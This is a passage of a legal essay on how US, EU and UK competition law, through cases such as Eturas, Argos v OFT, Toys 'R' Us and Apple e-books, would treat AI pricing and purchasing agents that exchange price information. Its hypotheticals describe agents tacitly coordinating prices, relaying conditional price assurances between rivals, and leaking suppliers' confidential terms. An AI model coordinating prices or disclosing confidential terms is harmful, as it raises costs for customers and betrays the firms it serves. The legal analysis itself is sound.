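The Federal Trade Commission's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006) gives three reasons for punishing an invitation to collude without proof that anyone accepted it. It can be hard to tell whether the rival accepted. Even an offer the rival ignores may help firms coordinate by disclosing what the sender wants. And a ban deters conduct with no legitimate business purpose. The FTC did not accept that speaking in public was a defence in itself. Analysts did not need the details of Valassis's offer, and its rival News America may have found a public offer more credible than a private one, since securities law forbids companies to mislead investors.

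In 2006 the chief executive of the truck rental company U-Haul told managers to raise rates, inform the rival firm Budget, and lower the rates again if Budget did not follow. The Federal Trade Commission quoted a memo that read "LET BUDGET KNOW". On a public call with analysts in 2008, the chief executive added that U-Haul would tolerate a price gap of 3 to 5 percent. In *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010), the Commission did not allege that Budget had agreed. Three commissioners wrote that such a case requires no proof of an agreement or of harm to competition.

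Both companies settled without admitting a violation. The FTC has also recognised that companies have good reasons to discuss strategy in public, and said in *Valassis* that it would probably not challenge a statement that securities law requires. Cases are harder when an announcement has some use for investors or customers and also suits a rival.

### Agents that only watch prices

A's agent may not need to announce anything, because it could raise its actual price to $80 and return to $70 if B's agent does not follow. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". An appeals court pointed to the difficulty of finding a remedy in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), asking how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

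Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, thinks the same gap protects software. *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says* (May, 2026) reports that he told a conference in March that tacit collusion by fully autonomous algorithms would be "tricky" to reach under existing law. By contrast, competitors that agree to use the same price-aligning algorithm can expect an investigation. Michaloski suggested that legislators might act once such collusion can be observed in real markets. There is a good argument for leaving it to them, because a breach of Section 1 can be a crime and a new statute could specify in advance what firms' software must not do.

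The argument against waiting is that the harm could spread. In *AI and Interdependent Pricing*, Davis and Reddy (2020) warn that AI might sustain high prices even among many sellers, where human managers would fail to coordinate. The legal scholar Richard Posner once argued that the law should condemn both tacit collusion and cartels because they do similar harm, but he later changed his mind.

In *Clamp-All*, Sethi proposes that tacit collusion becomes an unlawful "tacit agreement" when it depends on a mechanism that customers do not need and a court can remove. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), an estate agent in Washington hosted a private dinner for competitors and told them that his firm would raise its commission from 6 to 7 percent, whatever they did. Several of them followed. A court could forbid such announcements. Sethi puts the airlines' ticket dates in the same category, along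 with pricing software that sustains collusion.

Amazon's Project Nessie is a good test of this argument. The FTC alleges that this pricing algorithm predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price if they seemed likely to, and reversed the increase if they did not. It allegedly earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018. In 2024 a federal judge let the FTC's claim proceed, but treated Nessie as one firm's conduct. According to Sethi, this means the Sherman Act does not cover it, and the FTC Act does only if there is proof of anticompetitive intent.

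Customers could buy at Nessie's higher prices, and Amazon allegedly accepted lower sales as a result, so Nessie was not a free announcement. But it supports Sethi's point about remedies. According to the FTC, Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, so a court could order Amazon to leave it off without telling the company what to charge.

An agent built on a language model may have no such switch. If A tells its agent only to maximise profit, the agent may consider B's likely reaction whenever it works out a quote, as a human manager would. Researchers have begun to study this in simulated markets where sellers see only one another's prices. A court could ban the instruction "raise prices only when B is likely to follow", but if A never gave that instruction, the court would again face the question in *Clamp-All*. The airline decrees do not solve this problem,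 because they expressly let each airline take its rivals' public fares into account. They support Sethi's argument about tools for making proposals much better than the argument about agents that merely react.

### A's price list for next month

Suppose A's agent publishes a machine-readable price list on 1 March, showing a price of $80 from 31 March. C continues to pay $70. B's agent reads the list and changes nothing, and A's agent withdraws the increase on 25 March.

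B has done nothing that a US court could treat as acceptance, so a claim under Section 1 would probably fail. In the EU, the shipping case also gives little support for a claim against B, because the Commission reasoned that each carrier took part by making its own announcements. A is more exposed under Section 5. Its agent did roughly what U-Haul's managers were told to do, in a market with only one rival, where an invitation to collude is more likely to work. The outcome could depend on the agent's logs, which might show that the agent made the increase conditional on B's price, or that A expected its steel costs to rise in April and cancelled the increase when they did not.

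A could also argue that the notice helped C, which could have stocked up at $70 before the end of the month. This is a better defence than the airlines had, because C's purchasing agent can read the same list as B's agent. The defence would weaken if the public list contained codes useful only to competitors' agents, because A would find it hard to justify them as a service to customers.

The risk grows if B's agent answers. Suppose B posts $78 for 31 March, A changes its figure to $78, and both prices take effect that day. If this happens every few months, the two agents are bargaining much as the airlines allegedly did, and a court could treat the repeated exchanges as plus factors from which to infer an agreement. The EU's concern about the shipping companies would also apply, since both firms would be announcing future prices and adjusting them in response to each other.

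A could reduce the risk by not letting its agent withdraw a posted increase. A would then lose C's order whenever B stayed at $70, so it would have reason to post only increases it was willing to charge even if B did not follow. B might still follow, but that alone would be the kind of parallel pricing that is lawful under *Brooke Group*.

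## Eturas: a message that arrives through a shared system

Anyone can read a published price, so a competitor that does so has done nothing unusual. But in the European Union, a firm that receives a private message about prices from a rival and stays silent can become part of a concerted practice. The Court of Justice of the EU considered the limits of this rule in *Eturas* (2016), a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that received such a message through their shared booking software.

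### A notice at 12:20, a cap at 2:00

EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, which reproduces the judgment, describes an online booking system called E-TURAS. Travel agencies licensed it from the company Eturas and used it to sell package tours on their own websites. The licence did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. Each agency had a mailbox in the system and, as with email, had to open a message to read it.

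On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent at least one agency an email, entitled "Vote", asking whether online discounts should come down from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent a notice to the mailboxes of at least two agencies. The administrator wrote that, following the agencies' "proposals and wishes", the system would cut any discount above 3 percent to 3 percent from 2:00 pm that day. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight agencies then advertised a 3 percent discount.

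One agency reported the scheme to Lithuania's Competition Council. In 2012 the Council found that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in a concerted practice, because each agency that failed to object could assume the others would also keep to the cap. The fines totalled 5 million litas, about €1.4 million, but the agency that came forward paid nothing.

Some agencies said in their appeals that they had never read the notice, because E-TURAS brought in very little of their revenue. Others had sold nothing through the system while the cap was in force. The Council replied that E-TURAS had made cartel meetings unnecessary, and that a business cannot ignore messages about the tools it uses. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether sending the notice was enough to prove that the agencies knew about it, and whether their silence then made them liable.

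### From the notice to the infringement

The Court began with the rule that each firm must decide independently how to behave in the market. The rule forbids direct or indirect contact that reveals a firm's plans to a competitor, if the object or effect is to replace normal competition. A court can find a concerted practice only if firms concerted with each other, they later acted in the market, and there is a causal link between the two.

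The Court first considered whether the agencies knew about the notice, because an agency could not take part in a concerted practice over a notice it knew nothing about. Attending a cartel meeting usually proves that a firm knew what the others proposed, but a message in a firm's mailbox is weaker evidence of knowledge. The Court held that the presumption of innocence prevents a judge from concluding, just because Eturas sent the notice, that an agency ought to have known its contents.

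A judge could still rely on the sending of the notice, together with other objective and consistent evidence, to presume that an agency had known about the notice since that day. Such evidence might include the agency's answer to the "Vote" email or an advertisement for 3 percent discounts soon after the cap took effect. The agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it never received the notice, never looked at that part of the system or looked only later. National law decides how much evidence is enough, as long as it does not make EU competition law excessively difficult to enforce.

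If an agency knew about the notice and said nothing, a court could treat its silence as consent. The Court has long taken the same view of firms that attend cartel meetings without objecting, because their silence encourages the others and makes the scheme harder to discover. A court could not find that an agency unaware of the notice had joined the scheme just because E-TURAS limited its discounts, unless other evidence showed that the agency had consented.

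That left the causal link, which competition authorities rarely have to prove. In *Commission v Anic Partecipazioni* (1999), the Court presumed that firms that concert with each other and stay active in the market use what they have learned. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), where Dutch mobile operators had discussed their dealers' commissions at a single meeting, the Court held that one meeting could be enough and that national courts must apply the presumption. The reasoning is that a manager who has learned a rival's plans can hardly ignore them when setting prices. But the presumption covers only the use of information, so the Lithuanian authority still had to prove that each agency knew about the notice.

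### Objecting, reporting or ignoring the cap

An agency that knew about the notice could still escape liability through public distancing, which means openly rejecting the proposal. The legal scholars Heinemann and Gebicka note that in cases about meetings, the other cartel members must understand that the firm is rejecting the proposal. The travel agencies could not have met this standard because they did not know who else had received the notice, so the Court accepted a clear and express objection sent to the system's administrator.

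A travel agency could also report the scheme to the authorities. In *The Court rules on the burden of proof* (2016), the law firm Willkie advised companies that become aware of a concerted practice to distance themselves as quickly as possible or report it without delay. The agencies in *Eturas* had an hour and forty minutes between receiving the notice and the discount cap taking effect.

Lastly, an agency could show that it had systematically given discounts above 3 percent. According to Global Compliance News, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had thought that opposing the cap through conduct alone was not enough. The Court's answer is more convincing, because an agency that regularly took 5 percent off its tours was plainly not using the notice to coordinate its discounts. The discounts do need to be systematic, since cartel members often cheat and an occasional 5 percent discount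 would be consistent with membership.

### Fourteen banks and no cartel

The notice in *Eturas* proposed a common limit on discounts. Firms can infringe Article 101 with less than that, as a Portuguese case shows. In September 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks, including the country's six largest, a total of €225 million. The banks had exchanged information for more than ten years, according to the press release on the later EU judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024).

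The banks had told each other their current and future credit spreads, some of the risk variables they applied to loans, and their individual production figures. A spread is the margin a bank adds to a reference interest rate. If the reference rate is 3 percent and a bank plans to raise its spread from 1 to 1.5 percent, its borrowers will pay 4.5 percent instead of 4. Every bank can look up the reference rate, so a bank that knows a rival's next spread can work out the price the rival will charge.

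The authority treated the exchange itself as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove any effect on borrowers. It did not allege that the exchange was part of a wider scheme to restrict competition, according to Chambers' *The exchange of information between credit institutions could constitute a restriction*. In July 2024, in *Banco BPN/BIC*, the Court of Justice held that such an exchange could be a restriction by object and left the final decision to the Portuguese competition court. Guyon and Klein (2024), in *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)*, say this was the Court's first such ruling on a "standalone" exchange.

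It is less clear how far the ruling extends. Wingerter (2024), in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, lists the features that mattered: a detailed, reciprocal, monthly exchange in concentrated markets that new banks could not easily enter. Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025) argues that the judgment leaves firms less certain about what they may share. This criticism is fair for exchanges that have only some of these features. It is weaker for future prices, which no firm needs to learn privately from a competitor.

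The judgment also weakens the excuse that the information was about to become public. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lenders beware CJEU adopts wholistic approach to assessing standalone information exchange* points out that information may still be confidential when firms share it shortly before publishing it. If firm A privately tells firm B on Friday what it will charge on Monday, A cannot excuse this by saying that everyone will see the price on Monday, because B has had the weekend to prepare its own price.

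### One-way messages and common software

The Portuguese banks all gave and received information. A firm can also receive a rival's plans without asking for them or offering anything in return. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) cover this situation in their chapter on information exchange. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that the Commission rewrote the chapter to reflect the Court's case law and added guidance on one-way disclosure and indirect exchange.

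In the Commission's view, a single firm's disclosure can be enough for a concerted practice if a competitor asks for the information or accepts it, whether it arrives in a meeting, by email or through a shared algorithmic tool. The Commission presumes that the recipient has accepted the information and adapted its conduct, unless the recipient clearly states that it does not want such information or reports it to the authorities. This guidance follows *Eturas*, except that in that case the Lithuanian authority first had to prove that the agencies knew about the notice.

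The 2023 Guidelines cover algorithms for the first time, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*. The Commission accepts that firms may generally feed public data into pricing software, but it sees a risk of collusion when competitors put sensitive information into a pricing tool from the same supplier.

The Guidelines set out the Commission's position but do not bind the courts. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) welcomed the clarification but noted that it concerned areas where enforcers had been "pushing the boundaries of Article 101". One-way disclosure is one of the harder areas, because a firm cannot control what its competitors send it.

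### Hotel data in Britain

British courts and the CMA must generally follow principles that the EU Court laid down before 2021. *Eturas* therefore still carries weight in the UK, while the later *Banco BPN/BIC* judgment is at most persuasive.

The CMA's March 2026 statement on AI and collusion describes how competitors could exchange information through a common algorithm or data hub. They might only pool data there, receive recommendations based on everyone's data, or let the hub set their prices. The CMA considers that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody has said so. This can be reconciled with *Eturas*, because the Court only refused to infer from the sending of a notice what an agency should have known, and a firm that subscribes to a pricing service has usually read a description of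 how the service works.

The CMA has also changed its leniency policy, under which a firm that reports its own cartel can avoid a fine or pay a smaller one. The policy now covers firms that shared competitively sensitive information through a common algorithm.

A British case may soon test some of this. On 24 February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. It suspects that the hotel chains shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a data service that CoStar owns. Hotels send STR their results and can compare themselves with a chosen group of competitors. AltexSoft's *UK Regulator Questions Hotel Data Use by Hilton, IHG, Marriott* lists the main measures as the average daily rate, occupancy and revenue per room.

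If a hotel in Manchester learns that its competitors filled 95 percent of their rooms last night at an average of £140, it might raise its own rate for tonight. In its press release, the CMA warns of this risk but acknowledges that data tools can also intensify competition.

CoStar said it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a long-standing benchmarking platform that governments also use, according to HOTELS's *UK watchdog opens probe into three hotel chains and CoStar*. CoStar, IHG and Hilton said they were cooperating. According to the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA planned to gather information until August 2026 and had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence for a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case. As of early December, there were no reports that it had issued one.

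### Why the French authority sees no cartel yet

*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has five paragraphs on collusion between AI agents, based largely on companies' responses to a public consultation. The companies expected a risk only if agents took over pricing and negotiation. Shops' prices might then align without any agreement, especially if most shops used one of a few agents. One online retailer worried that prices could stay aligned for long periods even if no one intended it.

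The authority concluded that agents could still do too little for algorithmic cartels to arise, because they could not yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer on their own. This describes consumer shopping in France reasonably well, since agents there could not yet complete purchases when the opinion came out. It describes corporate purchasing less well, since suppliers say agents already negotiate in that setting.

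The authority's reasoning also leaves out the kind of coordination that occurred in *Eturas*. The travel agencies received a notice, said nothing and kept selling, without having to negotiate with each other. An AI agent can do all of this today. The opinion is advisory and does not prejudge future cases, and the authority said it would keep watching the risks it identified.

### A's price arrives at 3 a.m.

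Suppose firm A's agent sends firm B's agent an unsolicited message at 3:00 on a Thursday morning: "A will quote $80 from Monday." At 3:01 B's agent raises its quote for next week from $70 to $80, and at 5:00 firm C's purchasing agent orders 500 units at that price. C will pay $5,000 more than it would have the day before. B's sales manager reads the log at 9:00.

In the EU, A's message is plainly the kind of contact the Court forbids, because it reveals a future price to a competitor. It is harder to say whether B knew about the message at 3:00, when only its agent had read it. No EU court has decided this question.

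B would argue that a company knows only what its people know. Otherwise an authority could fine it over a message that no employee had seen or could have acted on, and a competitor could create that risk deliberately by sending messages at night. B would add that the presumption of innocence protected travel agencies that had not opened their mail, so it should also protect B, whose manager had not opened the log.

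The argument that B was aware of the message is stronger. A travel agency that never opened the Eturas notice could not have been influenced by it, whereas A's message changed B's price within a minute. B gave its agent the job of reading messages and setting prices, and EU law already holds firms responsible for what employees do within their jobs, even if senior managers are unaware of it. If only human reading counted, a firm could avoid the rules on information exchange by keeping people away from the log. A court would therefore probably treat the agent's reading as B's awareness, at least where the agent used what it read. B can also deal with nuisance messages by instructing its agent to refuse them.

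If a court did require a human reader, B's knowledge would start six hours later, at 9:00, when the manager learns what A plans and why B's quote went up. If she then leaves the quote at $80, she has done what the silent travel agencies did. She would be in a much better position if she restored the $70 price, objected to A in writing and refunded C's $5,000.

The marketplace notice from the first section, which proposed that no seller charge less than $80, is closer to the facts of *Eturas*. If B's agent stored the notice without processing it, B is like a travel agency that never opened the message, and B could use its logs to prove this more convincingly than an agency could prove that nobody had checked its mailbox. But most agents process whatever they receive, so few firms will be able to use this defence.

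### How an agent could distance its firm

B's agent could begin by replying to A: "B does not accept information about future prices and will set its own." It would object to the marketplace notice by writing to the operator, as the Court allowed in *Eturas*. Perhaps only A's agent would read the reply. If a firm counts as aware of a message once its agent has read it, A should also count as aware of B's rejection once A's agent has read it, but B would be safer sending a copy to a person at A.

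The reply gives B little protection if its agent sends it and raises B's price a minute later. The agent must also set the price without using the message. If the agent is built on a language model, it is hard to show that it ignored a message it had read. B could keep the quote calculated before the message arrived, or have a second copy of the agent, which never saw the message, calculate a new one.

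B may have its own reason to raise prices that morning, such as more expensive steel. A calculation saved at 2:55 that had already produced a price of $80 would be good evidence that the increase had nothing to do with A.

Undercutting A would not always show that B acted independently. In *Eturas*, discounts above the cap showed that an agency was ignoring it. But if B's agent raises its quote from $70 to $79, the new price is probably based on the information that A will ask $80, and C still pays $9 more. A quote that stays at $70 is much better evidence of independence.

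Finally, the agent should alert an employee, who can decide whether to report A to the authorities. The *Eturas* judgment sets no deadline, but a court may see little excuse for a delay of several days if B's agent could have objected in seconds.

### The same night in the United States

American law places no general duty on B to object and has no presumption equivalent to the one in *Anic*. C would have to prove that B entered into an agreement with A. The likely results under American and EU law differ most when B's agent reads the message and says nothing.

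| What B's agent does with A's message | Likely result for B in the EU and UK | Likely result for B under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it without processing it | B can probably show that it was unaware | No agreement |
| Reads it, stays silent and keeps quoting $70 | A court may presume that B used the message, but the unchanged price should rebut this | No agreement |
| Reads it, stays silent and raises its quote to $80 | Probably a concerted practice | Uncertain |
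| Rejects it and sets its price without it | Probably no infringement | No agreement |

The third row is uncertain because a price increase can be a way to accept an offer. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan, without first agreeing among themselves. C's case would be fairly strong if A's agent had written "we will charge $80 if you do". But the message only announced A's price, so B could argue that it reacted as it would have to a public price list, and that any seller would charge more once it knew its only rival was about to.

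A's private warning suggests that A expected B to follow, but it is stronger evidence of A's intentions than of B's. One night's events might not prove an agreement, but a monthly pattern would help C prove one.

A claim against the exchange itself would face a different problem, because B gave A nothing in return, whereas the box makers in *Container* gave each other price information. A faces more legal risk than B, because the FTC could treat A's message as an invitation to collude even if B's agent had deleted it.

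## Hasbro's toys: a supplier that carries plans between retailers

Rivals that never contact each other may share a supplier or customer that can pass their plans between them. The law cannot simply forbid that firm to discuss prices, because it has to negotiate them. British and American courts have therefore had to decide when dealings with a trading partner amount to coordination between competitors.

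### A price that lasts all season

In the late 1990s Argos and Littlewoods were Britain's two main catalogue retailers. Each published two catalogues a year and set its prices about two months before publication. It largely had to keep those prices for the season, so a retailer that printed a higher price than its rival for a board game could do little about it.

Hasbro, the maker of Action Man and Monopoly, believed that retailers were unhappy with their margins on its toys. In 1998 it began persuading them to charge its recommended prices. Argos was unlikely to agree without assurance that Littlewoods would not undercut it. Hasbro's account manager for Argos, Neil Wilson, asked the Argos buyer whether the recommended prices would be a problem. Wilson passed the answer to a colleague, Ian Thomson, who reassured the buyer at Littlewoods. Wilson also told Argos which products other retailers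 were likely to sell at the recommended price, without naming Littlewoods. There was no evidence that Argos and Littlewoods ever discussed the recommended prices directly.

On 18 May 2000 Thomson sent Littlewoods an email headed "Urgent – Pricing Initiative", listing products and prices "that Argos have committed to". Littlewoods charged the recommended prices for those products.

The Office of Fair Trading, the UK regulator at the time, concluded in *Agreements between Hasbro U.K. Ltd, Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd* (2003) that the three companies had fixed prices. The Competition Appeal Tribunal later reduced the fines to £15 million for Argos and £4.5 million for Littlewoods. Hasbro would have paid £15.59 million, but it paid nothing because its information had led to the scheme's discovery.

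### What each firm has to know

In *Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd v OFT* (2006), the retailers denied having any arrangement with each other. Lord Justice Lloyd, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, accepted that a supplier can make similar deals with several customers without connecting them, as long as no customer knows about the others' deals. But Argos and Littlewoods did know, and the court dismissed their appeals on liability.

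The judges set out a test for cases where a supplier passes one retailer's plans to another. The table shows how the toy case met that test for plans passed in each direction.

| What the authority must show | Argos's plans reach Littlewoods | Littlewoods' plans reach Argos |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer told the supplier its future prices, and a court can take it to have intended the supplier to pass them on to influence the market | Argos's buyer must have known that Hasbro was trying to bring all the retailers to its recommended prices | Littlewoods' buyer knew that Thomson would talk to others to make sure they charged the same |
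| The supplier passed the plans to a rival that knew the circumstances in which the retailer had disclosed them | Thomson said Argos would keep to the prices, and the buyer knew that Hasbro was talking to Argos | Wilson said what to expect from other retailers, and the buyer must have known where this came from |
| The rival used the plans to set its own prices | Littlewoods went along, expecting that Argos would not undercut it | Argos could raise its margins with less fear of being undercut |

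If the authority shows all this, the supplier and both retailers are parties to a concerted practice. The case is stronger when plans flow both ways, as they did here.

The Tribunal had proposed a wider test, under which it was enough that a retailer could reasonably foresee how the supplier might use its plans. The Court of Appeal thought this might go too far but did not need to decide. Its doubts were justified, because the wider test, read literally, could make ordinary haggling look like collusion. Any seller can foresee that a customer may show its quote to a rival seller.

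A court can infer intention from the circumstances, as it did in a case about football shirts decided in the same judgment. Before the Euro 2000 tournament, the sports chain JJB kept complaining to the manufacturer Umbro that a rival, Sports Soccer, was selling England shirts below the usual £39.99. JJB also told Umbro that it would not discount unless others did. Umbro used this to persuade Sports Soccer to raise its price, and then told JJB that it had succeeded. JJB argued that it had only asked Umbro to act, and that Umbro could have done so lawfully. The court replied that JJB must have foreseen and intended that Umbro would at least try to get Sports Soccer to raise its price.

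### Films, toys and e-books

A claimant in the United States has to prove the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, which is the agreement among the competitors themselves. The Supreme Court inferred such an agreement from thin evidence in *Interstate Circuit*. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*, the letter demanded that cinemas showing a film after its first run charge at least 25 cents, and that distributors keep their first-run films out of double bills.

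Nobody produced evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. But each knew that its rivals had received the same proposal, and they responded almost unanimously by radically changing how they did business. The Court did not believe this happened by chance. According to the headnotes of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), when a party offers weak evidence despite having stronger evidence, a court may also infer that the stronger evidence would have hurt that party. A firm that fails to produce its agent's logs might face the same inference.

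Judge Diane Wood (2000) had better evidence in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of America's toys, at an average of 30 percent above cost, while warehouse clubs such as Costco charged only about 9 percent above cost. In 1992 the retailer began pressing manufacturers to sell the clubs only special packs that shoppers could not easily compare with its own stock. The manufacturers were reluctant to give up a growing source of sales, and each feared that its rivals would keep supplying the clubs. So Toys "R" Us carried the message "I'll stop if they stop" between them. At least seven manufacturers, again including Hasbro, joined the boycott on that condition. Costco's toy sales had grown by 51 percent between 1991 and 1993, but then fell by 1.6 percent while its total sales kept growing.

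Toys "R" Us argued that each manufacturer had its own reason to please its biggest customer. The court agreed that some evidence supported this, and one FTC commissioner had thought the proof of an agreement among the manufacturers too weak. But the manufacturers had wanted to depend less on Toys "R" Us, and executives from Mattel and Hasbro said they had acted because their competitors would do the same. The court upheld the finding that the manufacturers had a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. It also upheld an order barring Toys "R" Us from telling one supplier about another's plans for selling to other retailers.

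In the e-books case, the contracts gave competitors a reason to act together. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015) describes how publishers resented Amazon's $9.99 price for new e-books. Apple offered to let them set the prices in its new store, mostly up to $12.99 or $14.99, and Apple would keep 30 percent as commission. But if an e-book sold for less elsewhere, its publisher had to match that price in Apple's store.

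For an e-book whose hardcover edition was priced at $25, Amazon paid the publisher about $12.50, even when it sold the e-book for $9.99. At $12.99 in Apple's store, the publisher would receive about $9.09. If Amazon continued to charge $9.99, the publisher would have to match that price in Apple's store and would receive only $6.99. Apple's contract was therefore attractive only if the publisher could take control of Amazon's price, and no publisher had enough bargaining power to do that alone.

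Apple told the publishers how many of their rivals had signed. When HarperCollins hesitated, an Apple executive asked Steve Jobs to tell its parent company "we have 3 signed so there is no leap of faith here". The heads of the five publishers that eventually signed phoned one another 34 times over three days in January 2010. The five publishers' average e-book price rose 23.9 percent within a year.

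Apple said it had only pursued its own interests and had, at worst, helped the publishers unwittingly. The court disagreed and applied the per se rule to both Apple and the publishers, because the rule depends on the kind of agreement, not each participant's role. A dissenting judge accepted that Apple had organised the conspiracy but thought this was justified because it helped Apple challenge Amazon, which had about 90 percent of e-book sales. The majority rejected this justification as "marketplace vigilantism".

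The evidence was weakest in *Interstate Circuit*, where the Court had to infer that the distributors had agreed. In the two later cases, witnesses and records showed a go-between assuring each firm that its rivals would act too.

### Why the same sentence can be lawful or unlawful

The football shirts judgment gives some support to a buyer that uses one seller's offer to bargain with another. In 2001 JJB cancelled an order with Umbro because Sports Soccer had bought Manchester United shirts at clearance prices that Umbro had not offered JJB. Lloyd described this as "a quite different situation", since JJB wanted a lower price for itself. The judgment also allows a supplier and a customer to discuss prices and margins, as long as they keep the discussion between themselves. Neither point directly covers a buyer that reveals one seller's quote to another, but a buyer that does so to get a discount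 is making the sellers compete.

Suppose fastener maker A tells its customer C that its price will rise from $70 to $80 next month, and C's purchasing agent passes this on to the agent of B, a rival seller. If C's agent then asks, "Can you stay at $70?", C is offering B the chance to win all 1,000 units, which would earn B $10,000 a month above its unit costs. If the agent instead adds, "A will go ahead if you do the same", C is asking B to give up that chance and raise its price too.

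B learns the same fact about A in both cases, and it might respond to the first message by quoting $79. C takes that risk whenever it reveals a high price. But in the first case, A gave notice to a customer that needed it, and nobody told A what B would do. In the second, A made its increase depend on B and needed C to bring back an answer. A court would want to know why A disclosed its price and what C told A afterwards, as well as what C wrote to B.

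### A log of haggling

At 10:00 on Monday, A's agent quotes C's agent $68 a unit for 1,000 units. At 10:04 C's agent writes to B's agent, "A has quoted $68. Can you do better?" B's agent offers $67 at 10:06, and C's agent accepts.

C saves $3,000 compared with the usual price. B earns $7,000 above its unit costs, which is more than the $5,000 it makes from half the order at $70. A loses the sale. Nothing suggests an agreement between A and B, because B used the quote to take A's customer. A may have foreseen that C would show its quote to B, but it did not intend this to keep prices up, so the Court of Appeal's test would not be met.

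This kind of haggling can still help an existing cartel. If A and B had agreed to charge $80, C's message would show B that A had cheated. B might doubt a human buyer, since buyers bluff, but would have less reason to doubt an agent that attached A's written quote. C could reduce the problem by writing "I need a price below $68" without saying whether anyone had offered it.

The words "A has quoted $68" would be harder to defend if they came from a steel company that supplies both A and B. If the steel company's agent had already told each firm that the other would hold its price at $80, the same words would report a breach, and B could ask the steel company to put pressure on A. Toys "R" Us did something similar when it collected manufacturers' complaints about rivals that were still supplying the clubs.

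### A log of assurances

Now suppose C has told its purchasing agent to secure next month's fasteners and avoid disputes with suppliers. At 9:00 A's agent says that A wants to charge $80 from 1 May, but only if B does too. At 9:02 C's agent passes this on to B's agent. At 9:03 B's agent replies that B was already planning the same increase and will go ahead if A does. At 9:04 C's agent tells A's agent, "B has agreed." Both firms quote $80 on 1 May.

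If a court holds the firms responsible for what their agents write, this log would probably satisfy the British test for each seller's disclosure to the other. Each seller disclosed its plan so that C would pass it on, each knew why the other had done so, and both prices rose. In the United States, the log would be strong evidence of a rim because it records two conditional promises similar to the one in *Toys "R" Us*.

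C's position is less clear. Under the e-books ruling, a court could treat C as a member of the conspiracy even though it does not compete with A and B. But C could argue that no sensible buyer would knowingly organise a scheme that cost it $10,000 a month. Apple could not argue this, because it wanted higher e-book prices so that it would not have to compete with Amazon's lower prices. C's argument would be much weaker if it resold fasteners and wanted its competitors to pay $80 too.

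### One agent that remembers every supplier

C's agent might buy from forty suppliers and store all their quotes, discounts and planned increases, and there is nothing wrong with that. Lloyd accepted that a manufacturer may routinely ask its distributors for their prices for its own commercial purposes, and distinguished this from collecting prices to share with its other customers. A buyer can rely on the same distinction when it keeps its suppliers' terms to compare them.

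C's agent may repeat to one supplier what it learned from another. Negotiating agents have leaked confidential terms in tests. If C's agent mistakenly tells supplier B about supplier A's planned price increase, A would have a good defence under the Court of Appeal's test because it did not intend B to hear of it. Under the Tribunal's wider test, A could be liable if such leaks were common enough to foresee.

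A's defence would also weaken with time. The Tribunal reasoned that because Hasbro was telling Argos about other retailers' plans, Argos must have realised that Hasbro was telling those retailers about Argos's plans. If C's agent regularly tells A what B intends to charge, A has the same reason to expect that its own plans are reaching B. If A continues to share them, a court may conclude that A wants B to know.

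An agent can also create a problem by asking many suppliers at once, with every address visible, not to supply a discounter that competes with C. Each supplier would then know that its rivals had received the same request, just as the film distributors knew. If the agent later reported who had accepted, it would be giving the kind of assurance that Toys "R" Us gave the manufacturers. Asking all forty suppliers for their best price in the same way is probably harmless.

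Firms other than C could also use that memory. If software company V ran the same purchasing agent for several buyers and pooled what it learned, A's terms with C could influence B's negotiations with a different customer. V might then become a hub itself, as tenants alleged of the rent-setting software company RealPage.

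## RealPage: rent software that pooled landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It estimates that it controls at least 80 percent of the American market for such software. Tenants, and later the government, accused it of using competing landlords' confidential data to push rents up. The fullest account is the complaint by the federal government and ten states, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled with the Department before trial, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

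### What landlords supplied and how the software used it

Landlords who used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), sent the company details of their leases every night. The data included the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of people who had visited or applied. Some of this never becomes public. For example, landlords advertise rents for empty apartments but not the rents they offer to tenants who renew.

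The two programs priced about 3 million apartments, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million. Customers of its property management and benchmarking products had also agreed to let the pricing software use their records.

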